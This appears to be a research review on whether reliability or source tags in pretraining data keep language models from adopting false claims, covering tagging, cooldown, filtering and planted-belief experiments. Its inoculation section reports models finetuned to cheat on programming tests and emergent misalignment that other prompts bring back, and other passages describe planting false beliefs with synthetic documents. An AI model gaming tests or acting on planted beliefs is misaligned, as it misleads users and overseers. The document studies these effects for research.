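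The researchers took 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as occupation, nationality and century of birth. They gave most of the people made-up aliases and turned the facts into questions that used only the alias. If Cleopatra's alias is "xyz", the training text contains "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Elsewhere it contains a definition that links the alias to the name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model could not already know what they meant.

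Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with a second tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the United Kingdom.

Each definition and each question was a separate training example, so the two never appeared together. To use "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" when predicting an answer about xyz, the model had to store the link between xyz and Cleopatra in its weights. Using a definition this way lowered the loss on the answer if the definition had the reliable tag and raised it if the definition had the unreliable one.

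In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. Suppose a definition with the reliable tag identified "bgn" as Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag identified "qwe" as Curie. The researchers then asked the model what qwe did. If it answered "scientist", it had internalised the definition despite the tag.

In the second stage, the model could lower its loss only by predicting the definitions, so it was not rewarded for treating the tags differently. It predicted both kinds of definition about equally well. Any difference in its later answers therefore had to come from what it learned about the tags in the first stage.

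Krasheninnikov and colleagues mainly used Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, and repeated the experiment 20 times with fresh aliases and tags. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definitions carried the reliable tag, a difference the researchers describe as small but significant. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias ("What is the name of qwe?"), accuracy was lower overall but the gap between the tags was larger.

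This result is the best evidence against the view that models learn claims regardless of context. The tag was a meaningless string, and ordinary training alone made it affect how the model learned from later text. The persona experiments with invented arithmetic could not show this, because they gave the model no new claims to accept or discount.

### What the effect depends on

Implicit meta-learning first became noticeable in Pythia models at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. One likely reason is that recognizing a wrong definition requires knowing relevant facts, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but the results with T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were hard to interpret.

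The effect does not require pretraining. In a toy version, the aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question was whether an alias's number was in a list. A small model trained from scratch on this data learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, though the effect was weak. An image classifier also showed the effect when its training data had at least 50 pairs of aliases and meanings.

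When the researchers added more training questions about each alias in the toy version, the model reached about 99% accuracy on new questions, but the definitions stopped making any difference. The model could presumably work out each number from the questions alone. A model may therefore learn little about a tag from subjects on which it has plenty of other text. This would be a problem for famous myths, because many pages already correct them.

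The tags also have to predict fairly well whether a definition agrees with the questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied α, the share of reliable-tag definitions that agreed with the questions and also the share of unreliable-tag definitions that disagreed with them. When α was 0.5, the tags carried no information and the model did not distinguish between them, though it still internalised definitions that agreed with the questions more than those that did not. As α rose, the model distinguished between the tags more.

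With α at 0.95, the model internalised false definitions tagged as reliable more strongly than true definitions tagged as unreliable, even though it had trained on questions and answers that showed which were true. If this carries over to real text, a myth on a site that is right 95% of the time could be harder to correct than the same myth without a tag. The model would also learn less from true statements on an unreliable site.

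### Results that count against tagging

The false definitions had some influence on the model's answers despite the unreliable tag. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition, even though all the unreliable definitions were wrong and the model had five training questions per alias from which to learn this. The researchers suspect the cause is simple association, because the alias and the wrong name appear next to each other.

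A third tag, which appeared only in the second stage, gave a more puzzling result. When asked for names, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages into one. The model still did worst with the unreliable tag, and the proposal depends mainly on the model discounting bad text. But the result makes it doubtful that the model had learned a rule as simple as "statements with this tag are true".

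The effect also depended on word order. It appeared with the standard order (tag, alias, name) and with the order alias, tag, name. When the alias came after the name, the model could hardly answer questions about the alias, and tags made no clear difference. This fits the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

When the tag came last, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and disappeared when the researchers asked for the name. One explanation is that the model predicts the name before it reaches the tag, so the tag can't change what it learns from that prediction. Tags at the end of a text, like the safety tags of Li, Tang and colleagues, may therefore teach a model to judge text without making it less likely to internalise what it has read.

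A footnote in the paper describes an experiment directly relevant to prose notes. The researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not", as in "qwe is not Curie". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as nationality. So even a plain denial only partly protected a model that had not been trained to use it. Slocum and colleagues' warnings had a similarly limited effect on plausible claims.

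### Why a tag might change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which could both be true. The first is gradient alignment. As the earlier formula for carry-over between tags implies, a training step on a definition teaches the model an answer about the same alias only to the extent that the gradients for the definition and the answer point in similar directions. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to recite the definition without changing its answers. On this hypothesis, the first stage changes the weights so that the gradients are better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. New definitions with that tag then affect the model's answers more.

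To check this, the researchers measured the gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients for definitions and for their questions had a higher cosine similarity when the definitions carried the reliable tag. So the tag already affected how much the model would learn from a definition it had never seen.

The researchers are less sure what produces the alignment. Theory suggests that training on small random batches favours weights at which the gradients for different examples point in similar directions, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. In the experiments, larger batches did weaken the effect, and it almost disappeared when each batch contained nearly all the data. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the larger batches may simply have made the model learn less. The effect of batch size matters because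 developers pretrain with large batches.

The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learn to use only the reliable ones when it answers. It would then store new definitions in the same two ways, and again use only those tagged as reliable.

If the model looks up the tag when it answers, its activations during a question about an alias might reveal which tag that alias's definition had. With the standard word order, linear probes could not detect the tag, or even whether the alias had a definition. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but the effect also occurs in the standard order, so it probably doesn't depend on looking up the tag at the time of answering. A weaker version of this explanation is still possible, in which the model looks only where reliable definitions are stored and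 finds nothing useful for the other aliases.

The two explanations have different implications for whether a model can know a myth without asserting it. Under selective retrieval, the myth would remain in the weights, and the model could perhaps still recall it when asked about superstitions. Under gradient alignment, the model would learn to predict the myth-repeating page under its tag, with little effect on its other answers. It is unclear whether it could still explain the superstition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test anything similar, because they asked only what an alias meant and not what an unreliable source had claimed about it.

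### A tag that states the fact

The definitions were short and artificial, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an experiment with ordinary-looking documents. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger wanted a single model that would believe whatever fact they put in a tag, so that they wouldn't have to finetune a new model for each fact.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each, several hundred documents that treated the fact as true. They put a tag in front of every document that stated its fact in one sentence. They trained the model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, to predict the document but not the tag. They then gave the model a tag containing a fact it had never trained on and asked questions about that fact. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the fact and did not cite the tag or the prompt as the source.

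On simple questions, belief in these unseen facts rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The 0.65 may include some answers that mention the tag, since an appendix gives about 0.54 for answers that never do. The variety of facts seems to have mattered more than repetition. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 100 raised belief in unseen facts only from 0.21 to 0.28.

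The model can therefore learn a general rule for a tag from a modest number of examples, in this case roughly that whatever the tag states is true. The rule even worked on false claims that people had written for a fact-checking dataset, though less well.

But this tag states a fact instead of rating one, and the fact was in the prompt when the model answered. The tag did not have to affect how much the model learned from a new document during training. So the experiment shows that models can learn to use a tag in the prompt, which is easier than what Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested. A tag that means "the following claim is false" might be just as easy to learn. Sutradhar and Roger apparently took that possibility seriously, because they included documents about true facts to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood.

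The results on side effects are more encouraging for tagging. The researchers asked each model whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The score is the average probability the model gave to "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Score | Average probability that an invented thing is real |
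|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on many facts, each stated in a tag | 0.842 | 0.116 |
| Trained on one fact without a tag (average of 25 models) | 0.620 | 0.343 |

The tagged model had trained on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 facts, and each of the others on 10,000 documents about one fact. It kept more of its ability to tell what is real, despite training on far more false text. The tag may have helped by accounting in advance for the strange things in each document. However, conversations, many of them answered by the original model, made up about 6% of the tagged model's training data and probably helped too.

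Those conversations were essential for keeping belief tied to the tag. Models trained only on the documents often asserted the false version even without a tag, at a rate of 0.56 with the lowest learning rate and 0.77 with the highest. With the conversations added, belief without a tag stayed at the original model's level at the lowest learning rate but rose at higher ones. A tag's success may therefore depend on training choices unrelated to its wording.

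A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it followed the fact in the tag about 90% of the time, but no more than 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger considered this a failure, but it is closer to success for someone who wants a model to treat a myth as something that a source claims.

### Instructions that inoculate a model

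Inoculation prompting is another case in which a few words at the start of a training example change what a model learns from it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both everywhere. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals.

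In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to cheating on programming tests. They finetuned models on code written only to pass the given tests, with a prompt that asked for such code. Across four settings, such prompts reduced how much of the bad behaviour the models learned, without much loss of useful skills.

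Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, and the arithmetic of the loss supports this. If a model gives the next token a probability q, the loss −log q pushes up that token's score with strength 1 − q. Suppose an English-speaking model gives a Spanish word a probability of 2%, so the push is 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.10, and training changes the model's weights much less.

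Inoculation depends on the meaning of the instruction. Tan and colleagues also used it against emergent misalignment in models finetuned on insecure code. An instruction that described the behaviour worked, but a random string did not, nor did a similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaw in the code. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited the bad behaviour more strongly before training also inoculated better against it.

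Tan and colleagues combined this with learned tags. They first taught a Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then finetuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of these prompts in front. "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. As with the random tags on definitions, earlier training made the prompts affect later learning, though again not quite reliably.

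### From behaviour to facts

It is harder to say whether inoculation works for false claims. On this account, an instruction to pretend that a particular claim is true should work because it makes the claim easier to predict, while a warning that the document is false should do little because it does not. Slocum and colleagues' results agree with this, except that their longer warning failed even though it summarised the claim and so should have made it easier to predict.

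The conversational format does not explain the difference either. When Slocum and colleagues put a warning into conversations without the instruction to pretend, the warning reduced belief only in the egregious claims. An instruction to act out the claim seems to have an effect that verdicts and summaries do not.

If that is right, the most useful tag for a myth may be one that leads the model to expect the myth. A note such as "The writer believes that vaccines cause autism" would do this, as would the address of a conspiracy site the model already knows, but a bare "false" would not. No one seems to have compared these kinds of tag on factual claims.

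Facts also differ from habits in what the model falls back on. A model that doesn't learn to speak Spanish falls back on English, which it already speaks. If it doesn't internalise a myth, it has to fall back on the truth, which it may never have learned if the claim is recent. Inoculation would then leave it uncertain at best.

Inoculation also doesn't remove the behaviour it suppresses. Tan and colleagues could bring back the misaligned behaviour fairly easily with other system prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for inoculated versions of GPT-4.1, even under system prompts it describes as benign. Some of this would be welcome for a myth, because the model should be able to state it when a user asks what people believe. The danger is that the model might also give the myth as its own answer.

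### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published pretraining run appears to have tagged debunked claims and then tested whether the model treated them as true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues name realistic training data as the next step for their work. Such a run could use existing techniques but would need careful design.

The corpus should contain two groups of false claims, and every document that asserts one should carry an unreliable tag. The first group teaches the model what the tag means, so other documents in the corpus should rely on the true versions of those claims. The second group is for testing, so nothing else in the corpus should mention its subjects. The model may treat claims in the first group as false because of those other documents, but only the tag could make it do so for the second group.

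The test claims should be plausible, because those are the ones on which warnings failed. They should also be new to the model, and different runs should swap which version of each claim is false. Both versions need to appear in the same mix of styles. Otherwise the model could identify the false documents by their style, as the persona hypothesis predicts, and researchers would mistake this for an effect of the tag.

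Several models would then train on versions of the corpus that differ only in the tags or in which of the two groups of claims they include.

| Version of the corpus | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No documents on the test claims | Belief without any exposure |
| Documents without tags | Belief from repetition alone |
| Tags assigned at random | Any effect of the extra tokens |
| Random-string tags that predict falsehood | Whether the model can learn a tag's meaning from the corpus |
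| Prose notes that predict falsehood | Whether plain words add to this |
| Prose notes, without the teaching claims | Whether plain words are enough by themselves |

Let B₀ be the rate of belief without exposure, B₁ the rate with untagged documents and B₂ the rate with tagged ones, all measured with no tag in the prompt. The share of the damage that the tag prevents is

$$P = 1 - \frac{B_2 - B_0}{B_1 - B_0}$$

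If 10% of answers follow the false claims without exposure, 60% after untagged documents and 35% after tagged ones, P is 0.5. A P near zero for every kind of tag would support the pessimistic view. If random strings had an effect only when they predicted falsehood, models can use tags, and the earlier warnings failed because the models hadn't been trained to use them.

The experiment needs many claims. Suppose a tag lowers belief from 40% to 30%. With 500 claims in each condition, and counting each claim once, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the effect would be clear. With 52 claims, the number Churina and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

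Tests of belief should include direct questions, related tasks and arguments against the claim. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) adds another useful test. It gives a model examples in which true claims sound true and false ones sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tests it on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true. A single checkpoint could therefore mislead, so the direct test should average over several.

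A second set of questions should check whether the model still knows the myth. The model should be able to say who believes the claim, recognise it in a message and explain why it is wrong. Without these questions, a tag that made the model learn nothing from the tagged documents would look like a success.

Separate training runs should vary how often the tags are right and whether the model is trained to predict them as well as the text. A tag that was right 95% of the time made Pythia accept errors that its other training data contradicted. When Slocum and colleagues included their neutral marker in the loss, the model adopted the planted claims less firmly.

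Researchers could run a smaller experiment first. They would finetune one model on the existing synthetic documents, with their warnings, for many claims at once, and add ordinary text that states the truth about half of the claims. If the warnings then kept the model from learning the other half as true, that would be good evidence that the earlier models' training had given them no reason to use the warnings. If the warnings still had no effect, a full pretraining run would be harder to justify, though a model trained with the tags from the start might learn to use them better.

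## What a tagged model says when the prompt has no tag

Most prompts will not have a reliability tag, so the practical value of tagging depends heavily on how the model answers untagged prompts, even if it has learned exactly what the tags mean.

### Why a model needs some untagged text

If every training passage has a tag, the loss does not constrain q(x), the probability the model gives to a text without a tag, so two models with the same loss could behave quite differently on an untagged prompt. Training also does little to teach the model to infer a text's source from its opening words, because the tag already identifies the source.

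Gao and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model on four mixtures of tagged and untagged text, then tested each version on prompts without addresses to measure the damage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text | Ten-benchmark average | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 64.8 | 35.2 |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
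| 90% with addresses, 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 63.7 | 39.9 |
| Addresses for the first 90% of training, none for the last 10% (MeCo) | 56.7 | 63.8 | 38.5 |

When every training document had an address, the model's average score was 5.4 points below the standard model's. Its score fell by almost 28 points on CommonsenseQA but by only 1.4 on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

The cooldown in the last row repaired nearly all of this. It continues the same run on fresh documents without addresses, after the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. The model probably already knew the everyday facts and only needed to learn to use them without a tag, since such small updates are unlikely to have taught it those facts from scratch. Doubling the cooldown to 20% of training made almost no difference (56.8%), and a 30% cooldown did slightly worse (56.2%).

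The damage doesn't appear in every measure. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models on news articles tagged with their web address, country and continent. When tested without tags, these models predicted articles from their own continent somewhat better than models trained without them. But how well a model predicts text is a poor guide to how well it answers questions. Gao and colleagues' MeCo model had slightly worse perplexity than the standard model but answered more questions correctly.

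TruthfulQA shows the opposite pattern from the averages. The model that saw no untagged text did best, at 41.0%, followed by the two that saw 10%, and the one that saw only untagged text did worst. This fits the idea that a model's default on myths comes from its untagged text. However, weak models also tend to do well on TruthfulQA. The standard model scored 39.1% after only a tenth of its training, so the 41.0% may just mean that the model works badly without tags. Longer cooldowns, which contain more untagged text, also didn't lower the score, which was 38.5% with a 10% cooldown, 39.0% with 20% and 39.2% with 30%.

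### What the default is for a myth

A cooldown on ordinary text shows the model the same myths again, this time without tags. In the example of 100 passages, let s be the kind of site a text comes from. If the prompt affects the answer only through what it reveals about the source, then

$$p(\text{assert} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{prompt})\, p(\text{assert} \mid s)$$

Myth-repeating sites assert the myth 90% of the time and reference sites 5%. If w is the weight the model gives to myth-repeating sites, it asserts the myth at a rate of 0.05 + 0.85w. With a neutral prompt, w is 0.6, the share of myth-repeating sites in the corpus, so the model asserts the myth 56% of the time by default. A model trained without tags has the same default, so tagging makes no difference for a user who types no tag.

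A prompt worded like a post on a conspiracy forum might raise w to 0.9, which would raise the rate to about 82%. To get the rate below 10%, the developer would have to reduce w to below about 0.06.

A cooldown on reference text alone could move the default towards 5%, because the only untagged passages about the myth would then come from reference sites. This selective cooldown requires the developer to decide which sites count as reference sites.

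The model could still imitate conspiracy forums, so a prompt could still lead it to repeat the myth. A prompt that raises w from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of a myth-repeating source by six. Suppose a selective cooldown has lowered w to 2%, so that the model repeats the myth just under 7% of the time by default. The same prompt then raises that rate only to about 14%. But if a user pastes in a long post that is 100 times as likely to come from a myth-repeating site, the rate rises to about 62%.

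### The grammar experiments

The formula assumes that the model is good at inferring a prompt's source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on artificial text that training with tags can weaken this ability.

They generated the text with context-free grammars, which build a sequence by repeatedly replacing each symbol with two or three others according to fixed rules. Every sequence went through five rounds. Each round used one of two sets of rules, chosen at random, so there were 32 possible grammars. The five choices resemble a document's source because they shape the whole sequence without appearing in it.

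Each tag revealed the first, the first three or all five of these choices. The researchers blanked out the tags on half the training sequences, so the tagged models saw a much larger share of untagged text than models trained with MeCo do. As in MeCo, the loss was computed only on the text.

They then gave each model the start of a valid sequence, without a tag, and had it write the rest. The table shows how often a parser found the result grammatical.

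| Choices the tag revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

On prompts of five tokens, the models trained on detailed tags almost always failed. On prompts of 25 or more, the model trained on full tags did about as well as the one trained without tags, and the models trained on partial tags did a few points better. Tagging therefore hurt performance on short prompts far more than it helped on long ones.

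Probes used to predict the choices behind a sequence from the models' activations gave similar results. After about five tokens, they did no better than chance on the models whose tags had revealed three or five choices, but clearly better than chance on the model without tags. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of this gap had closed.

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the task of continuing a prompt x with text y into two parts. If j stands for the choices a tag can reveal,

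$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, j)$$

The formula for untagged prompts also applies here, with grammars in place of websites. Tags make it easier for the model to learn p(y | x, j), how to continue a text from a known source, but leave it worse at p(j | x), working out the source from the text. A long prompt makes the source obvious, so the tags only help. With a short prompt, the model's poor guess about the source leads to a poor continuation.

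The explanation seems incomplete. On untagged text, all the models had nearly the same loss, even at individual positions. At the fifth token, the loss was 0.8867 for the model without tags and 0.8866 for the one with full tags. A model that is much worse at guessing the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next token. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the gain in one part offsets the decline in the other, but it would be surprising if the two cancelled so exactly.

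Results on real web text fit the general pattern, but the effects are much smaller. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that a model trained with coarse quality scores fell 0.9 points behind the standard model when the prompt contained only the question. With five worked examples in the prompt, it was about level. When they tried to reproduce MeCo, their model was half a point behind without examples and level when the prompt included examples.

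The probe results in *Beyond URLs* need not conflict with this. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with tags encoded a document's topic, quality and author better than the standard model did, but their probes mostly used the activations at the 100th token. By that point, the tagged models in the grammar experiments had largely caught up.

Questions about myths are often short. If a tagged model can't infer the kind of source from a dozen tokens, its rate may stay near 56% however the user words the question. Conspiratorial wording then wouldn't raise the rate, but sober wording also wouldn't bring it down to about 17%, as it otherwise could. Even 56% may be too optimistic, because the grammar models wrote ungrammatical sequences when they lacked information, rather than falling back on a sensible average. A chatbot's system prompt might help by making every prompt longer, especially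 if the developer writes it in the style of a reliable source.

### A reliable tag in every prompt

The developer could add the reference tag to every prompt. The ideal rate is then 5%, and no cooldown is needed. Korbak and colleagues greatly reduced toxic text with a fixed tag, their good token.

The effect on factual questions is much smaller. Fan and colleagues put "Quality Score: 5", the highest rating, before every question they gave their model trained with quality scores. The model's average score over nine benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 47.0%, hardly more than the standard model's 46.7%. On TruthfulQA, the invented fact-checking address helped Gao and colleagues' MeCo model no more than it helped the standard model.

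*MAPLE* tests more directly whether a tag can make a model choose between competing answers. A model asked when the school year starts is likely to answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia. Mukherjee and colleagues collected 1,700 such questions, each with different correct answers in two countries, and put the country and continent in the prompt as a tag. They counted how often the model's preference between the two answers changed correctly with the country.

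Their 3-billion-parameter model trained with tags did this for 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without tags but given the same information in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Training with tags helped a little, and perhaps more in the larger model, but models of both sizes usually failed to switch. A model that still prefers September under an Australian tag might also go on asserting a myth under a reference tag. The comparison is loose, though, because both answers about the school year are true somewhere. Larger models may also switch more readily.

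A fixed tag also works only where the developer controls the whole prompt. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the tag out. A false claim elsewhere in the prompt can also override a reliable source's web address, as it did with the vaccine headline given to Grover.

### Leaving some tags off

Tag dropout means leaving the tags off a random share of the training text. Korbak and colleagues did this for 1% of sentences and Fan and colleagues for 10% of documents. Unlike a cooldown, tag dropout lets the model handle untagged prompts at any point in training. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the mixture with 10% untagged text scored 0.3 points lower than MeCo, a small difference between single runs.

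Random dropout leaves the default for myths at 56%, because the untagged passages come from the two kinds of site in the same 60:40 ratio as the rest. If the developer instead tagged every passage except the reference ones, the absence of a tag would indicate reliable text, and the ideal default would be 5%. Maini and colleagues' safety tag works this way, since it marks only unsafe text.

Selective dropout is sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the developer leaves the tags off 10% of reference passages and accidentally leaves them off 1% of myth-repeating ones. Myth-repeating sites then supply 13% of the untagged passages, and the default rises from 5% to about 16%.

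There is some evidence that the choice of untagged text matters. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, adding ordinary conversations helped stop models from asserting a false fact when its tag was absent. Many of the answers in those conversations came from the original model, so they showed the default behavior the researchers wanted to keep.

Selective cooldowns have less evidence behind them. Gao and colleagues showed that the last tenth of training can greatly change how a model handles untagged prompts, but they used ordinary web text without selecting it for reliability. English Wikipedia alone would be far too small for a selective cooldown of the same length, so the developer would have to add many other reliable sites or repeat the same pages.

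Much of the cooldown text would not mention the myth about mirrors. That text could help with the myth only if the model learned a general rule, that untagged text comes from reliable sources, and applied it to mirrors. The persona hypothesis predicts that the model would do this if reliable sources have enough in common. If the model learned only the facts in the cooldown text, what it says by default about other myths would stay about the same.

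Neither method directly addresses the difficulty with short prompts. Tags at the end of a text might, because predicting them trains the model to infer a source from the text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that fine-grained topic labels at the end raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.3%, coarse quality scores raised it to 47.1%, and URLs made almost no difference. But in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, tags at the end had less effect on what the models internalised than tags at the start, so a developer might want both.

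Predicting a tag at the start of a text doesn't give a model the same practice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes starting each training text with a readable string that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict this string as well as the text, until a later training stage excluded the string from the loss. Because the string comes before the text, predicting it can teach the model how common each kind of source is, but not how to recognise a source from its writing.

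### After post-training

Even without an explicit tag, an assistant's prompts have a chat format that works much like one. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special symbols mark the user's and the assistant's turns, and web pages rarely contain those symbols. Post-training teaches the model which persona to use when the symbols appear. In the formula, this can lower the weight of myth-repeating sites for every prompt in the chat format.

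Post-training is probably the most practical remedy, because developers do it anyway. It already seems to account for much of chat models' improvement on old myths. Joshi and colleagues made Alpaca much more truthful on TruthfulQA by finetuning it on true answers, though it did not clearly improve on other misconceptions. Alpaca had not been pretrained with the kinds of tag discussed here, so these results don't show whether tagging would make a truthful persona easier to select. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether tags could improve post-training.

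Tags can still affect a model after a lot of further training without them. MeCo's cooldown contained 16 billion tokens without addresses, yet afterwards the Wikipedia address still made the model's text less toxic, and a trivia site's address still improved its answers. Finetuning often uses far less text, so it would probably not erase the tags' effect completely. But it changes the assistant's answers more directly than a cooldown does, and a tag that still affects how the model continues a web page might have little effect on what it tells a user.

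The best evidence that tagging has a lasting benefit comes from safety research. Maini and colleagues' tags still reduced compliance with harmful requests after safety training and further finetuning. But refusing a harmful request is different from correcting a myth, so the tagged model's advantage may not carry over.

If a model still responds to tags after post-training, it may respond to the unreliable ones too. A user could paste in a conspiracy site's address, deliberately or as part of a link, and shift the assistant towards that site's claims. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when prompts that resembled training data brought back bad behaviour even without the quarantine token. A developer would therefore need to test a tagged assistant on prompts containing unreliable addresses and conspiratorial wording, as well as on plain questions.

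## Tagging compared with filtering and rewriting, and the cost of wrong tags

Deleting the 60 passages from myth-repeating sites would lower the ideal model's default to 5% without a tag in the prompt or a cooldown. A pasted link couldn't make the model imitate those sites, because it wasn't trained on them. Deletion also works if models internalise claims regardless of the tag, since a model can't internalise a claim that isn't in its training data.

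### How well deletion works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly filtering keeps knowledge out of a model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge about bioweapons. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last stage of training.

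On questions where a model had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers detected no loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology by finetuning the models on about 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

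A deleted myth would probably be easier to put back than a deleted field of technical knowledge, because a myth fits in a sentence and a technical field takes a lot of text to learn. Slocum and colleagues used only about 20 million tokens to plant each of their false claims.

The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A chatbot that searches the web could pick up a myth that was filtered out of its training data in the same way, and it might never have read a rebuttal.

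Whether filtering works depends on what else the filter removes. A developer worried about bioweapons wants the model to be ignorant of the whole subject, so a crude keyword list is enough. With vaccines, the developer wants to delete InfoWars and keep the CDC, but both use the same keywords.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the biology documents to be wrong, subtly in one version and blatantly in another, and added the false versions to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and finetuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the correct facts. They suspect that errors invented separately for each document don't add up to a coherent belief. If so, scattered mistakes in a corpus may matter less than myths, which many people repeat in the same form.

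### What a model loses with the text

The main argument against deleting false claims is that a model has to know a myth to recognise it in a message, explain where it comes from or correct it. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of toxic text.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of two public corpora. For the toxicity filters, they scored documents with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after finetuning on labelled examples. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, recognised toxicity best on every test set.

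Toxicity filters also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects. The strictest one kept 61% of the C4 corpus and lowered the average score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the loss of training data may explain the drop, but their other results cast doubt on this as the full explanation. A filter for low-quality text that kept 73% of C4 raised the average by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%. The toxic documents evidently contained something useful, and forums that repeat myths probably do too.

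Filtering had more mixed results in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. They dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the rest until the model had trained on as many tokens as the other models. Filtering came first or second at avoiding bad text in all three tasks, and it beat control tokens on code style. But on personal information and code, its output differed more from GPT-3's than any other method's did, though this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. On programming problems, filtering was the only method that caught up with ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts at each.

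Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, compared clean text, tagged text and untagged bad text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Models trained with more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, and toxicity could be detected more accurately from their activations with simple probes.

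The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, either with a prompt asking for respectful output or by steering, which shifts a model's activations along a direction that a probe associated with toxicity. They also trained two models on tagged text. One model's text had a numerical toxicity score before each sentence, and the other's had a prose note such as "This is a non-toxic post". Lower numbers are better in the table.

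| Training text and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, respectful prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Tagged with scores | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| Tagged with prose notes | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
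| 10% from 4chan, respectful prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

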